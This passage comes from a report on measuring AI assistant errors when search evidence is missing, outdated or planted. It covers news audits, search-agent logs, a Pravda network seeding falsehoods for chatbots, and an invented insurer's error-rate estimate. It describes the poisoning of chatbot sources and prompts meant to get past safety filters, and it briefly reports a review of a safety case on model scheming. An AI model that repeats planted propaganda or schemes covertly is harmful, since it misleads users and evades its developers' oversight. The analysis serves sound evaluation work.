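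|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated | 678 | 675 | 675 | 681 | 2,709 |
| Significant sourcing problem | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Significant factual error | 135 | 124 | 94 | 111 | 464 |
| Of these, misreported the broadcaster's own content | 61 | 77 | 67 | 83 | 288 |

In 288 of the 464 seriously inaccurate answers (62%), the assistant misreported content from the broadcaster it cited. The other 176 could involve outdated pages, misread articles from other publishers, or mistakes from parametric knowledge. The EBU confirms that misreading and outdated sources both caused errors but does not count them separately.

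The 62% figure is a rough guide. Assistants sometimes wrote "according to" a broadcaster without linking to anything, so they may not have retrieved any article to misread. The wording of the questions also steered assistants towards the broadcasters' content, and broadcasters that normally block AI assistants lifted their blocks for the test. In ordinary use, missing evidence probably causes a larger share of the errors.

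Still, many of these errors seem to have occurred when good evidence was available. An experiment that reports only the drop in accuracy from the clean baseline leaves out such errors, because the baseline already includes them.

### One wrong answer, three possible causes

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025. More than five weeks later, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave a broadcaster an answer that named him as the current Pope, although Leo XIV had succeeded him.

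Copilot cited the Dutch Wikipedia page on Francis and gave the date of his death in the same answer, so it apparently had the fact it needed but failed to conclude that he was no longer pope. ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which is unrelated to the papacy, so its search may have failed and it may have answered from training. Gemini cited nothing, and nothing in its answer indicates the cause of its error.

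An experimenter could produce the same wrong answer by removing every document dated after April, but that would imitate at most one of these failures. Fixing that failure by improving the search would not have helped Copilot.

Assistants also made errors when evidence was really missing. Perplexity found nothing about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB and concluded that, according to GPB, Musk had not made one. As GPB pointed out, a lack of coverage is not a denial. In other cases, the assistants said that a broadcaster had no articles on a subject when it had several. A deletion experiment can hide this second error, because "the archive contains nothing on this" is true once the experimenter has removed every relevant article, and may be scored as fully correct, even though the same sentence would be false if a search had missed existing articles.

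The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added. The organisers chose core questions on which broadcasters had published articles, so refusing would rarely have been right. The low refusal rate therefore does little to support the EBU's inference that the assistants answer whether or not they can do so well. A better test of overconfidence would include questions that nobody could yet answer and check whether the assistants said so.

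### The effect of the questions

The error rate for the same set of assistants depends heavily on what the auditors ask. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The number of host countries stayed the same, but the death toll changed as rescuers found more victims, so articles from different days gave different figures.

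An audit using only questions like the first would have reported a rate about five times as high as one using only questions like the second. The EBU's organisers had to choose their questions well in advance, which left fewer stories that were still developing, but they did not choose them to trip the assistants up. The 45% is an average over 30 questions, each included once. An estimate for ordinary users would have to weight each question by how often people ask it, since some come up far more often than others.

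Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes a Polish replication with similar results, so the broad finding does not depend only on these 30 questions in western and eastern Europe and North America.

### Correct answers that their links don't support

The AI start-up Oumi audited AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above search results, for the *New York Times*. It ran 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a public set of factual questions, in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer model. According to Search Engine Land, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

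Oumi also checked whether the linked pages supported the answers. The Decoder reports that they failed to fully support 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February. Combining the two measures gives the share of all answers that were both correct and supported:

- October: 85% × 63% = 54%
- February: 91% × 44% = 40%

So the product became better at giving users the right answer, but its answers became harder to check. Google objected that the study had "serious holes".

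The unsupported answers may come from parametric knowledge. SimpleQA is public, and the newer model may have learned more of the answers in training. Google's system could also have used pages that it did not link to. Testing the model without documents would help to distinguish these explanations, as it did in the DeepStress experiments, but an outsider can't turn off the search behind an AI Overview.

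The links also give only weak evidence about whether poor sources cause errors. Facebook was a source for 7% of the incorrect answers and 5% of the correct ones, according to The Decoder. Even if that small gap is real, the questions that lead to Facebook may be more obscure, and a model would make more mistakes on obscure questions whatever the source.

### What search logs record

Logs cover far more cases than audits because nobody has to grade them. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that search agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a free search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. They grouped the requests into 3.97 million sessions by topic and timing, and had a language model label how each query in a sample of sessions differed from the one before.

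About a third of the follow-up queries (32%) nearly duplicated the previous one. In sessions that sought a fact, the share reached 43% by the ninth step. In one of the paper's examples, an agent asked for the same thing six times with small changes in wording. Agents may have repeated queries because the evidence was missing and they were stuck, because they were checking an answer they had already found, or because their developers had programmed them to retry. Ning and colleagues could not tell which, because the logs contain neither the agents' final answers nor any record of whether those answers were correct.

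DeepStress makes each document true or false independently of the others. In DeepResearchGym's logs, however, near-duplicate queries returned largely the same documents. On average, 78% of the documents returned by either query were returned by both. Suppose half of all documents are false and an agent searches three times, reading one document each time. If the documents are independent, the chance that all three are false is 12.5%. If the same document comes back every time, the chance is 50%. DeepStress may therefore overstate how useful repeated searching is, at least for agents that only reword their queries.

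Most real sessions were also much shorter than the simulated ones. Nearly half consisted of a single query, and about 95% had ten or fewer. DeepStress allowed 100 searches, and its rankings of agents settled only after about 50, so they may not hold for agents that stop after five. However, the grouping may have split some long tasks into several sessions, which would make real tasks look shorter than they were.

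Evidence can also influence what an agent looks for next. On average, 54% of the new words in a follow-up query had appeared in documents that the service returned earlier in that session. This doesn't prove that agents take their search terms from what they read, since a query and a document on the same subject will share words anyway. If they do, a false name in one document could send the next search in the wrong direction.

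None of this shows how common evidence problems are. Ning and colleagues report no rate of missing, outdated or conflicting search results, and neither does the EBU audit, which graded answers rather than the full set of documents behind them. Annotators could estimate a rate from the logs by rerunning a random sample of queries and judging the results, since the researchers released the anonymised queries and the service searches fixed snapshots of the web. The estimate would apply only to researchers' agents from 558 internet addresses. It would also probably overstate how much outdated material a live search engine returns, because a fixed snapshot lacks anything published after it was taken.

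### Publishers that disappear from the evidence

Experimenters usually delete sentences or documents one at a time, but on the web an entire publisher can disappear at once if it blocks an AI company. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, reports on a study by IPPR, a British think tank, of more than 2,500 links in answers to 100 news queries. The BBC supplied 41% of the news links in Google's AI Overviews but none in ChatGPT or Gemini, where the *Guardian* was the most cited news source.

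Blocking by publishers removes evidence on a large scale, and the loss is far from random. Each publisher decides whether to block, and some negotiate payment for access, as the *Guardian* has with OpenAI. The loss may do little harm to answers about national politics, which every newspaper covers, but a lot to answers about a local council that only one outlet follows. Deleting the same number of articles at random would spread the loss across outlets and almost never remove every account of an event.

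The IPPR figures count links, and another AI model wrote the queries, so they do not show whether the missing publisher made any answer worse. They do show that blocking doesn't guarantee a publisher's absence, since the BBC also blocks Perplexity's crawler but was the news source Perplexity cited most.

### Planted stories and the choice of prompts

Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites that spreads pro-Kremlin falsehoods, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, argue that its real audience is chatbots. Their employer, NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

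A few weeks later, a second team found a rate of 5%. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts. Researchers in Manchester and Bern ran each prompt four times per chatbot in each city, which gave 32 answers per prompt and 416 in all. The table shows how often each of the three kinds of prompt led a chatbot to cite a Pravda site.

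| Subject of the prompt | Prompts | Answers | Cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad false claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| False claims taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims that matched Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| All | 13 | 416 | 34 (8%) |

The same chatbots, tested on the same day, produced no citations for the broad claims and a citation rate of 13% for the specific ones. The 8% average therefore depends on the researchers' decision to write three prompts of one kind and ten of the others.

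The choice of chatbots matters just as much. Copilot gave only 104 of the answers but produced almost all the citations, so its rate was close to a third, higher than the average across all four chatbots.

The rate also depends on what the researchers count. Of the 416 answers, 34 cited a Pravda site, 21 endorsed a false claim, and only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Many of the remaining citations came with a warning that the claim was unverified. The Manchester and Bern researchers accuse NewsGuard of counting claims that a chatbot flagged as disinformation together with claims it repeated as true. They also object that NewsGuard chose obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and did not publish the full set. Without the prompts and the coding rules, nobody can work out how much each of these differences contributes to the gap between 33% and 5%.

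An earlier NewsGuard audit by Sadeghi (2024) also found that chatbots repeated planted stories about a third of the time. Those stories came from websites posing as local newspapers. The agreement between the two audits adds little evidence, because both started from falsehoods that NewsGuard had already traced.

### Manipulation or a lack of better sources

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* concludes that the citations come from "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, rather than from successful manipulation. The paper argues that if the network had influenced the chatbots generally, its sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of prompts. Instead, they appeared only for narrow claims that hardly anyone else had written about.

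The two explanations are compatible. A propagandist who understands search engines would choose poorly covered subjects, because a planted story about an obscure laboratory in Armenia faces no competition. The paper notes that people can create data voids artificially. Its results suggest that flooding the web with articles did not displace good sources on well-covered subjects, but they can't show whether Pravda's publishers meant to exploit gaps in coverage.

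Links are also an incomplete measure of influence. Seventeen of the 21 answers that endorsed a false claim did not cite a Pravda link to support it. The chatbot may have found the claim on another website, learned it in training, or agreed with a suggestion in the prompt.

The EBU audit shows that ordinary questions, not just narrow ones, can bring up propaganda sites. When the Czech public broadcaster asked why Volodymyr Zelensky does not wear suits, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited prvnizpravy.cz, a site that the Czech army's secret service had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. The EBU does not report that the answers repeated anything false. The question was in Czech, while the Pravda prompts were all in English, which has more reliable sources. An English-language audit may therefore underestimate the problem for speakers of smaller languages.

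All the Pravda figures apply only to questions about known falsehoods. If one question in 10,000 concerned such a claim, even NewsGuard's 33% would mean about one affected answer in 30,000. The companies that hold the records could work out how often people ask such questions, and the Manchester and Bern researchers call on them to publish the figure in aggregate.

### An article from 2006

In the EBU audit, a BBC journalist asked Copilot, "Should I be worried about the bird flu". In its answer, Copilot incorrectly said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, which it had taken from a BBC article published in 2006.

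Asked a question about the present, Copilot retrieved an article that was almost 20 years old and repeated its news without mentioning its age. The article came from a trustworthy publisher, and nobody had tampered with it.

An experimenter could imitate this by giving a model the old article in place of a recent one. Running the case with each article would show whether the old one caused the error, which the audit can't show. But the experiment would leave out several things that affect how much harm such an error does.

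Facts go out of date at different rates. A statement about a vaccine trial goes out of date within a few years, the name of the current pope may stay correct for decades, and a person's birthplace never changes. An operator that makes every document ten years older would treat these facts alike. In real use, the danger comes from outdated facts on pages that are still easy to find, so an experimenter would need to know how often search engines rank such pages above newer ones.

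The swap also leaves out repeated searching. A second search could turn up a recent article on bird flu or return the same one. The published answer does not show whether Copilot searched again.

Whether the error matters then depends on the reader. Someone worried about bird flu might find the supposed trial reassuring. The Reuters Institute's survey of news audiences, as summarised in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026), found that 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they get from them. Only 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. But only about 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, so the share among regular users could be several times higher.

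Finally, a person may catch the mistake. The BBC's journalist did, but checking was part of the job, and some of the journalists in the audit needed several hours for a single answer. Few readers would spend that long. In this case an outdated page led to a wrong statement, but any harm to a reader is hypothetical, because a journalist asked the question and nobody relied on the answer.

### What observers cannot see

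The clean baseline is the hardest thing to recover from a deployed system. The answers about the Myanmar earthquake may have been poor because the articles disagreed or because the question was difficult, and no one can rerun that week with consistent articles. The EBU audit accidentally came close to solving this problem when broadcasters lifted their blocks on AI assistants. Asking the same questions with the blocks on and off would have produced matched pairs with real documents, as long as the auditors checked the links to confirm that the blocks worked.

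Auditors also need to know the truth, which is hard and sometimes impossible to establish. When Perplexity named five of Vladimir Putin's children, the Canadian broadcaster CBC could say only that such information is never officially public. The EBU's project teams rechecked the significant problems journalists had reported. This rechecking removes false alarms but is much less likely to find errors the first journalist missed.

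Public reports of errors over-represent absurd ones. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 errors, 100 absurd and 900 subtle, and users report 30% of the absurd errors and 1% of the subtle ones. Absurd errors then make up 30 of the 39 reports (77%) but only 10% of all errors. A researcher who designed degradation operators to match these reports would reproduce mostly absurd failures, even though most of the assistant's errors were subtle.

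The products change, too. The BBC ran a smaller audit six months before the EBU's, and its share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two. But the BBC used paid versions of three assistants the first time and free versions the second, which should have made the results worse. The second set of questions also contained fewer breaking stories, which should have improved them. By the time the EBU published its report, OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The audit can be repeated with the same 30 questions, but the assistants and the web pages they search have changed.

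## Arguing from an experiment to a deployed system

Suppose a travel insurer uses an AI system to decide claims. Customers upload receipts, bookings and letters from airlines or doctors. The system pays the claim, rejects it, asks for more papers, or passes the file to a human claims handler. The insurer has tested it on deliberately damaged files and now wants to know how often the whole process reaches a wrong decision in ordinary use. (The insurer and its figures are invented.)

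Getting from the test to an answer takes nine steps. Each addresses an objection that a sceptic could raise if the insurer skipped that step.

| Step | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and its strength | "You showed that an error is possible, then wrote as if it were common." |
| 2. List the evidence problems in real files and estimate their prevalence | "Real files hardly ever look like that." |
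| 3. Imitate each problem with several operators | "Your result depends on one way of deleting things." |
| 4. Run manipulation checks | "The edit didn't do what you think it did." |
| 5. Add control conditions | "Any edit would have had that effect." |
| 6. Vary the severity | "You picked the strength that gave you this result." |
| 7. Test the whole system | "A second search or a human would have caught it." |
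| 8. Grade a small sample of natural cases | "Real damage is different." |
| 9. Combine the results, bound the unknowns and monitor | "You left out what you didn't test, and things change." |

### The claim and the files

The insurer wants an error rate, which is the most demanding kind of conclusion to support. It has to specify the version of the system, the insurance claims covered and what counts as an error. Here an error is a final decision to pay or reject that experienced assessors would overturn after making their own enquiries. Asking a customer for a missing receipt isn't an error, because it isn't a final decision. The insurer should also set a limit on errors in advance, say 9% of all claims, or it could call almost any result acceptable.

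Next, assessors read 1,000 randomly chosen claims and assign each to exactly one evidence condition. This goes fairly quickly because they don't have to judge the decisions. They find that 120 claims (12%) have papers missing, so the true share is roughly 10% to 14%. Another 3% contain contradictions, and 2% have problems that none of the insurer's tests imitates, such as a receipt that belongs to another customer.

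Forgery is too rare to measure this way. If one claim in 1,000 contains a forged document, a sample of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of containing none, and the assessors would probably miss a good forgery. The insurer therefore takes its figure of 0.1% from the fraud department, which counts only the forgeries it has caught.

### Damage with controls

Documents go missing from real claims in several ways. Customers forget an attachment, photograph only the front of a two-sided form, upload one page twice, or send a letter without its enclosure. The insurer writes an operator for each and measures error rates of 9%, 13%, 17% and 21%. The four problems are about equally common in real claims, so it reports the average, 15%, instead of the 9% it would have reported with only the first operator.

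For the manipulation check, two people who don't know what the experimenter changed read a sample of the damaged files. They look for the gap and for any other page that supplies the missing fact. Suppose a fifth of the files still show the amount on a bank statement, and the process errs in 4% of those, as it does with clean files. The 15% error rate across all the damaged files would then include these, and the rate in files that really lack the amount would be nearly 18%.

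Control conditions help to explain why errors rise. The insurer runs four versions of each claim:

| Version of the claim | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| All papers intact | 4% |
| Harmless text of equal length deleted, such as standard terms | 6% |
| A needed paper deleted | 15% |
| No papers, only the claim form | 35% |

Deleting a needed paper raises the error rate by 11 points. About 2 of those points come from deleting any text of that length, and the other 9 from losing the paper's content. The last row shows that the remaining papers still help. If the process had erred on only 10% of claims when given no papers, the incomplete files would have been misleading it.

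Whether to subtract the 2 points depends on what is wrong with the real files. A forgotten attachment leaves the other pages unchanged, but a bad scan may disturb the layout as the deletion did. For planted contradictions, a suitable control is a true document written by the same language model and inserted in the same place. If the true document also increases errors, the extra length or the writing style is partly responsible.

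The severity of the degradation can change the result as much as the choice of operator does. The process makes errors on 12% of claims with one paper missing, 20% with two missing and 32% with three or more missing. Among incomplete claims in real use, 70% lack one paper, 25% lack two and 5% lack more, so the weighted average error rate is 15%. A tester who always removed three papers would have reported about twice that rate.

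### Retries and reviewers

The error rates above are for the whole process, including the handlers' review. On its own, the model errs in 30% of incomplete claims, and 15% still end in a wrong decision after review. That rate would be 6% if handlers caught 80% of the model's mistakes, as they do on complete files. They catch fewer on incomplete claims because they see the same incomplete files as the model.

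To measure this fairly, the insurer mixes test claims into the handlers' ordinary work. The handlers have consented to this in general but are not told which claims are tests. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) lists automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily), alert fatigue and time pressure among the predictable weaknesses of human oversight. A handler who knows that a file is a test and has an hour to spend on it may show none of these weaknesses.

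Requests for more documents are harder to reproduce because an artificial file has no customer to answer them. The experimenter has to answer instead, supplying the deleted page as often and as late as real customers do. Someone who withheld a damaging document will rarely send it when asked, so files that simulate withholding need a different reply.

### The first estimate

The insurer multiplies each condition's prevalence by its error rate and adds the results.

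| Condition | Share of claims | Error rate | Errors as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.9% | 4% | 3.32% |
| Missing evidence | 12% | 15% | 1.80% |
| Contradiction | 3% | 30% | 0.90% |
| Manipulation | 0.1% | 70% | 0.07% |
| Unlisted problems | 2% | unknown | 0% to 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 6.1% to 8.1% |

The lower total applies if the process gets every claim with an unlisted problem right, and the upper total applies if it gets them all wrong. The range leaves out any uncertainty in the other figures, so it is not a confidence interval.

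More than half of the expected errors with a known cause occur in clean files. Even if a perfect remedy for missing papers cut the error rate in the affected files to 4%, the total would fall by only 1.3 points.

### A sample of real incomplete claims

The assessors now draw 100 claims at random from those that really arrived incomplete, including ones that nobody complained about, and find 25 wrong decisions. Replacing 15% with this 25% error rate raises the total by 1.2 points, to between 7.3% and 9.3%.

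No weighted average of the four operators' error rates could reach 25%, since the highest was 21%. Incomplete claims may be harder than average, or papers may go missing in a way that no operator imitates. The gap could also be due to chance, because 25 errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate as low as 18%.

That uncertainty carries over to the total. The table shows the effect of finding the same 25% error rate in samples of different sizes.

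| Incomplete claims graded | Wrong decisions | Plausible error rate (95% interval) | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 14% to 40% | 6.0% to 11.1% |
| 100 | 25 | 18% to 34% | 6.4% to 10.4% |
| 400 | 100 | 21% to 29% | 6.8% to 9.8% |

With a sample of 40, the insurer could not even rule out the experiment's 15%. With 100, it can reject that figure but still can't tell whether it has met its 9% limit. Grading 400 would not settle that either, because the unlisted problems alone could add as much as 2 points. Investigating those problems would be a better use of the assessors' time. If they showed that the process errs in at most half of them, the upper end in the last row would fall to 8.8%.

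The other rates have sampling error too. If the 4% for clean claims comes from 40 errors in 1,000, the true rate could be from about 3.0% to 5.4%. Clean claims are so common that this range moves the total by about 2 points, as much as the uncertainty from grading 100 incomplete claims.

### Fraud as a scenario

The 0.07% for manipulation is less reliable than the other entries in the table because it is based on a count of detected forgeries. It also assumes that forgers, unlike those in the earlier invoice example, won't change tactics once they find a weakness.

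The insurer should therefore report a forecast for the conditions that arise by accident and add fraud as a scenario. For example, using the 25% rate for missing papers, the total would be 8.9% to 10.9% if forged papers rose to 2% of claims and 90% of them succeeded. The insurer can check whether it could survive such a campaign, but it has no data to calculate how likely one is.

An error rate also doesn't show how much fraud costs. Suppose an ordinary mistake costs €200 and a successful forgery €20,000. At the current rates, forgeries make up about 1% of the known errors but cost about as much as all the other errors combined, roughly €14 per claim received.

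### Combining many cheap results with a few good ones

Instead of discarding the experiment's 15%, the insurer can use the natural sample to correct it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for this:

estimate = average of *f* over many cases + average of (*Y* − *f*) over the graded cases

Here *f* is an easily obtained measurement and *Y* a trustworthy one. The second term estimates the error in *f* and corrects for it. In every application in that paper, intervals that skipped this correction and treated the predictions as true missed the right value.

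For the insurer, *Y* is whether the assessors overturn the decision on a claim that arrived incomplete. Many customers send the missing document later, so an experimenter can remove a document from the completed file to make an artificial twin of the original claim, then run the process on it. An automatic score for the twin serves as *f*. Suppose the process errs on 15% of 2,000 twins. The assessors also grade both versions of 100 further claims, and find 24 errors in the real versions and 14 in the twins. The estimated error rate for claims that arrive incomplete is 15% + (24% − 14%) = 25%.

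How much this helps depends on how often the errors fall on the same claims. If 12 of the 100 claims go wrong in both versions, the margin of error is about 7.2 points, compared with 8.4 for the real claims alone. In that case, the twins add as much precision as grading about 34 more claims. If only three go wrong in both, the margin grows to 11 points, and the insurer would do better to ignore the twins. A refinement multiplies *f* by a weight λ in both terms. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the cheap measurement is biased, and that a good choice of λ keeps it at least as precise as an estimate from the graded cases alone.

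Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried the method on robot arms that pick up objects. They paired 60 real tests with simulated copies and added up to 700 more simulations. When real and simulated scores correlated at 0.72, the interval narrowed by 14%, which saved over a quarter of the real tests. At a correlation of about −0.05, the simulations did not help. They also averaged many simulated runs from slightly different starting positions, because one real run and one simulated run can differ by chance. The insurer could likewise run each twin several times.

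In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) report a computer simulation in which 500 human labels and 1,000 cheap proxy labels were equivalent to about 1,100 human labels when the proxy's correlation with human labels was 0.9, but only about 500 when it was 0.1. They stress that a poor proxy widens the confidence interval but doesn't invalidate it.

That guarantee holds only if the graded and ungraded cases follow the same distribution, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) specifies. The insurer can arrange this by choosing the 100 claims at random from all those with twins. But claims whose missing paper never arrived have no twins, and they include the ones where a customer withheld it. The 25% doesn't cover them, so the assessors have to grade a separate sample. Badithela and colleagues faced a similar problem because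 their extra simulated objects came from an online library rather than the collection of about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They acknowledge that one shared collection would have been ideal.

The experimenter must also finish designing the operators before looking at the graded claims. Martinon and colleagues assume that the proxy was trained on separate data. If the experimenter adjusts the deletions until they reproduce the errors in the 100 graded claims, the correction calculated from those claims will be too small.

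Martinon and colleagues recommend the standard intervals only with at least 50 human labels, or 50 per group if the analyst divides the cases into groups. With fewer labels, they suggest intervals based on resampling the data. The method also corrects the estimate towards whatever the graders decide. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) calls such grades ground truth because they define what the analyst is measuring, though they may contain errors. If the graders and the system accept the same doubtful receipts, the estimate will treat those decisions as correct.

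### Whether the experiment is still worth running

100 real claims can outweigh thousands of artificial ones, so the real claims are largely sufficient for estimating the error rate on a common problem. The insurer should use the assessors' 25% or the combined estimate, and should not average 15% and 25% just because both numbers are available. This is the extrapolator's circle again, and grading real cases avoids it by measuring the error rate directly.

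Rare problems are harder to collect from real files. The assessors would have to open about 830 files to find 100 incomplete claims, about 3,300 to find 100 contradictory ones, and 100,000 to find 100 forgeries, even if they recognised every forgery. An experimenter can make 100 forgeries in a day. The error rate on these may not match the rate on real forgeries, but testing with them can reveal a weakness before a forger finds it.

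The real claims also don't show what caused the errors. The system may have misjudged a claim without a receipt because the receipt was missing, or because the customer's story was confusing from the start. In an experiment, the experimenter can put the receipt back and run the claim again. If most of the errors disappear, asking customers for receipts is worth the delay.

Experiments are also useful before a new system has a track record. Past claims can help at this stage too, because once the assessors have established the right decisions, the insurer can run every new version on the same files. But developers who see those files repeatedly may tune the system to them, whereas an experimenter can keep producing new damaged files.

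### Sound and unsound conclusions

The same results can support a careful sentence or a careless one.

| Strength of claim | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| A failure can happen | "The process wrongly paid 3 of 200 claims after we deleted the only receipt, and real claims do arrive without receipts." | "We deleted receipts from 200 claims and saw no wrong payment, so missing receipts are safe." |
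| One system is more robust | "A made fewer errors than B under all four operators and on 400 real incomplete claims, and the differences were larger than chance would explain." | "A made fewer errors than B when we deleted one attachment, so A handles missing evidence better." |
| The system errs at a certain rate | "We estimate that the process decided 6.4% to 10.4% of this spring's claims wrongly, if forgeries were as rare as we believe and our other rates are accurate." | "The process errs in 15% of incomplete claims, as our test of 5,000 damaged files proves." |

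If a test of 200 claims found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5%. The unsound statement about the rate fails for a different reason, which is that it applies a figure from files damaged in one particular way to real files. Testing 5,000 files makes the 15% precise for that kind of damage, but the assessors found a rate of 25% in real files.

NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US government's standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second have wider intervals because they include the uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the set. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. For the insurer, the wider population would be more claims damaged by the same operators, so even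 the wider interval doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the results hold for real damage.

### Safety cases and defeaters

The insurer's argument now depends on several estimates and assumptions that the final percentage doesn't show. Engineers in other industries record such arguments in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

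A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "the process decides no more than 9% of travel claims wrongly". It divides this into smaller claims, for instance about prevalence and each error rate, and gives the evidence for each. It should also record defeaters, or reasons a claim might fail. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, which could fail if the drone meets unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

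Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater, including its source, its scope, its severity and the risk that remains after a response. They propose putting these on a standard card. For the insurer, one might read:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The process errs in 15% of claims with missing papers. |
| Defeater | Unless real incomplete claims are harder than the ones we damaged. |
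| How we found it | Assessors graded 100 real incomplete claims and overturned 25 decisions. |
| Where it applies | Travel claims with missing papers, under the current version of the system. |
| Effect | Adds 1.2 points to the overall error rate. |
| Response | Replace 15% with 25%. |
| Remaining risk | The true rate could be as high as 34%. |
| When to look again | After a change to the model or the upload page, or if incomplete claims exceed 14%. |

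The format is new. Gohar and colleagues have tried it on two systems but have not yet run user studies, so nobody knows whether the cards lead to better decisions.

Barrett and colleagues examined a real safety case for the gap between testing and ordinary use that the insurer also faces. In it, Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. For each body of evidence, they asked whether the tests were a reasonable measure of the relevant ability, whether the model really did badly on them, and how far the results carried over to deployment. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the abilities on those tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment.

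Some of the reviewers' objections apply directly to degraded evidence. They could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards, which step 7 settles for the insurer. DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself but did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. However, the reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, and they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research.

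Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case can also become "paper safety", a document that merely approves a decision someone has already made. They argue that engineers should develop the case from the start of a project until the system is retired, whereas much work on AI safety cases concentrates on release. Similarly, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) found that, in 112 studies, criteria for what counts as acceptable were often underspecified, and no more than 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and governance after release.

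### Keeping the estimate current

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that tests before release are not enough, because controlled tests leave out much of what happens in real use and a model can respond differently to the same input. Their NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, is based on workshops and a literature review. They found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but few validated methods for doing it.

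The insurer can start by tracking prevalence, which is easy to measure. Suppose a new phone app raises the share of incomplete claims from 12% to 20%, and the share of clean ones falls by the same amount. The overall error rate rises by 1.7 points, even though the process handles each kind of claim as before. Error rates take more work to track, since the assessors have to grade a few randomly chosen claims every month.

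The safety case should be updated with the results. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) left this as future work, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) addresses it. The 2026 paper points out that a defeater in a purely qualitative argument either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. The insurer needs something in between, because a month with more errors than expected should lower its confidence in the case without necessarily overturning it.

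An ordinary 95% interval is designed for a single look at a sample of fixed size, so checking the results every month gives it more chances to miss the true value. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulators with a few real tests to produce intervals that stay valid however often the analyst checks them. They demonstrate the method on synthetic examples and assume that the system and its real-world performance stay fixed, so the insurer would have to start a new interval after a change of model or a surge in forged receipts.
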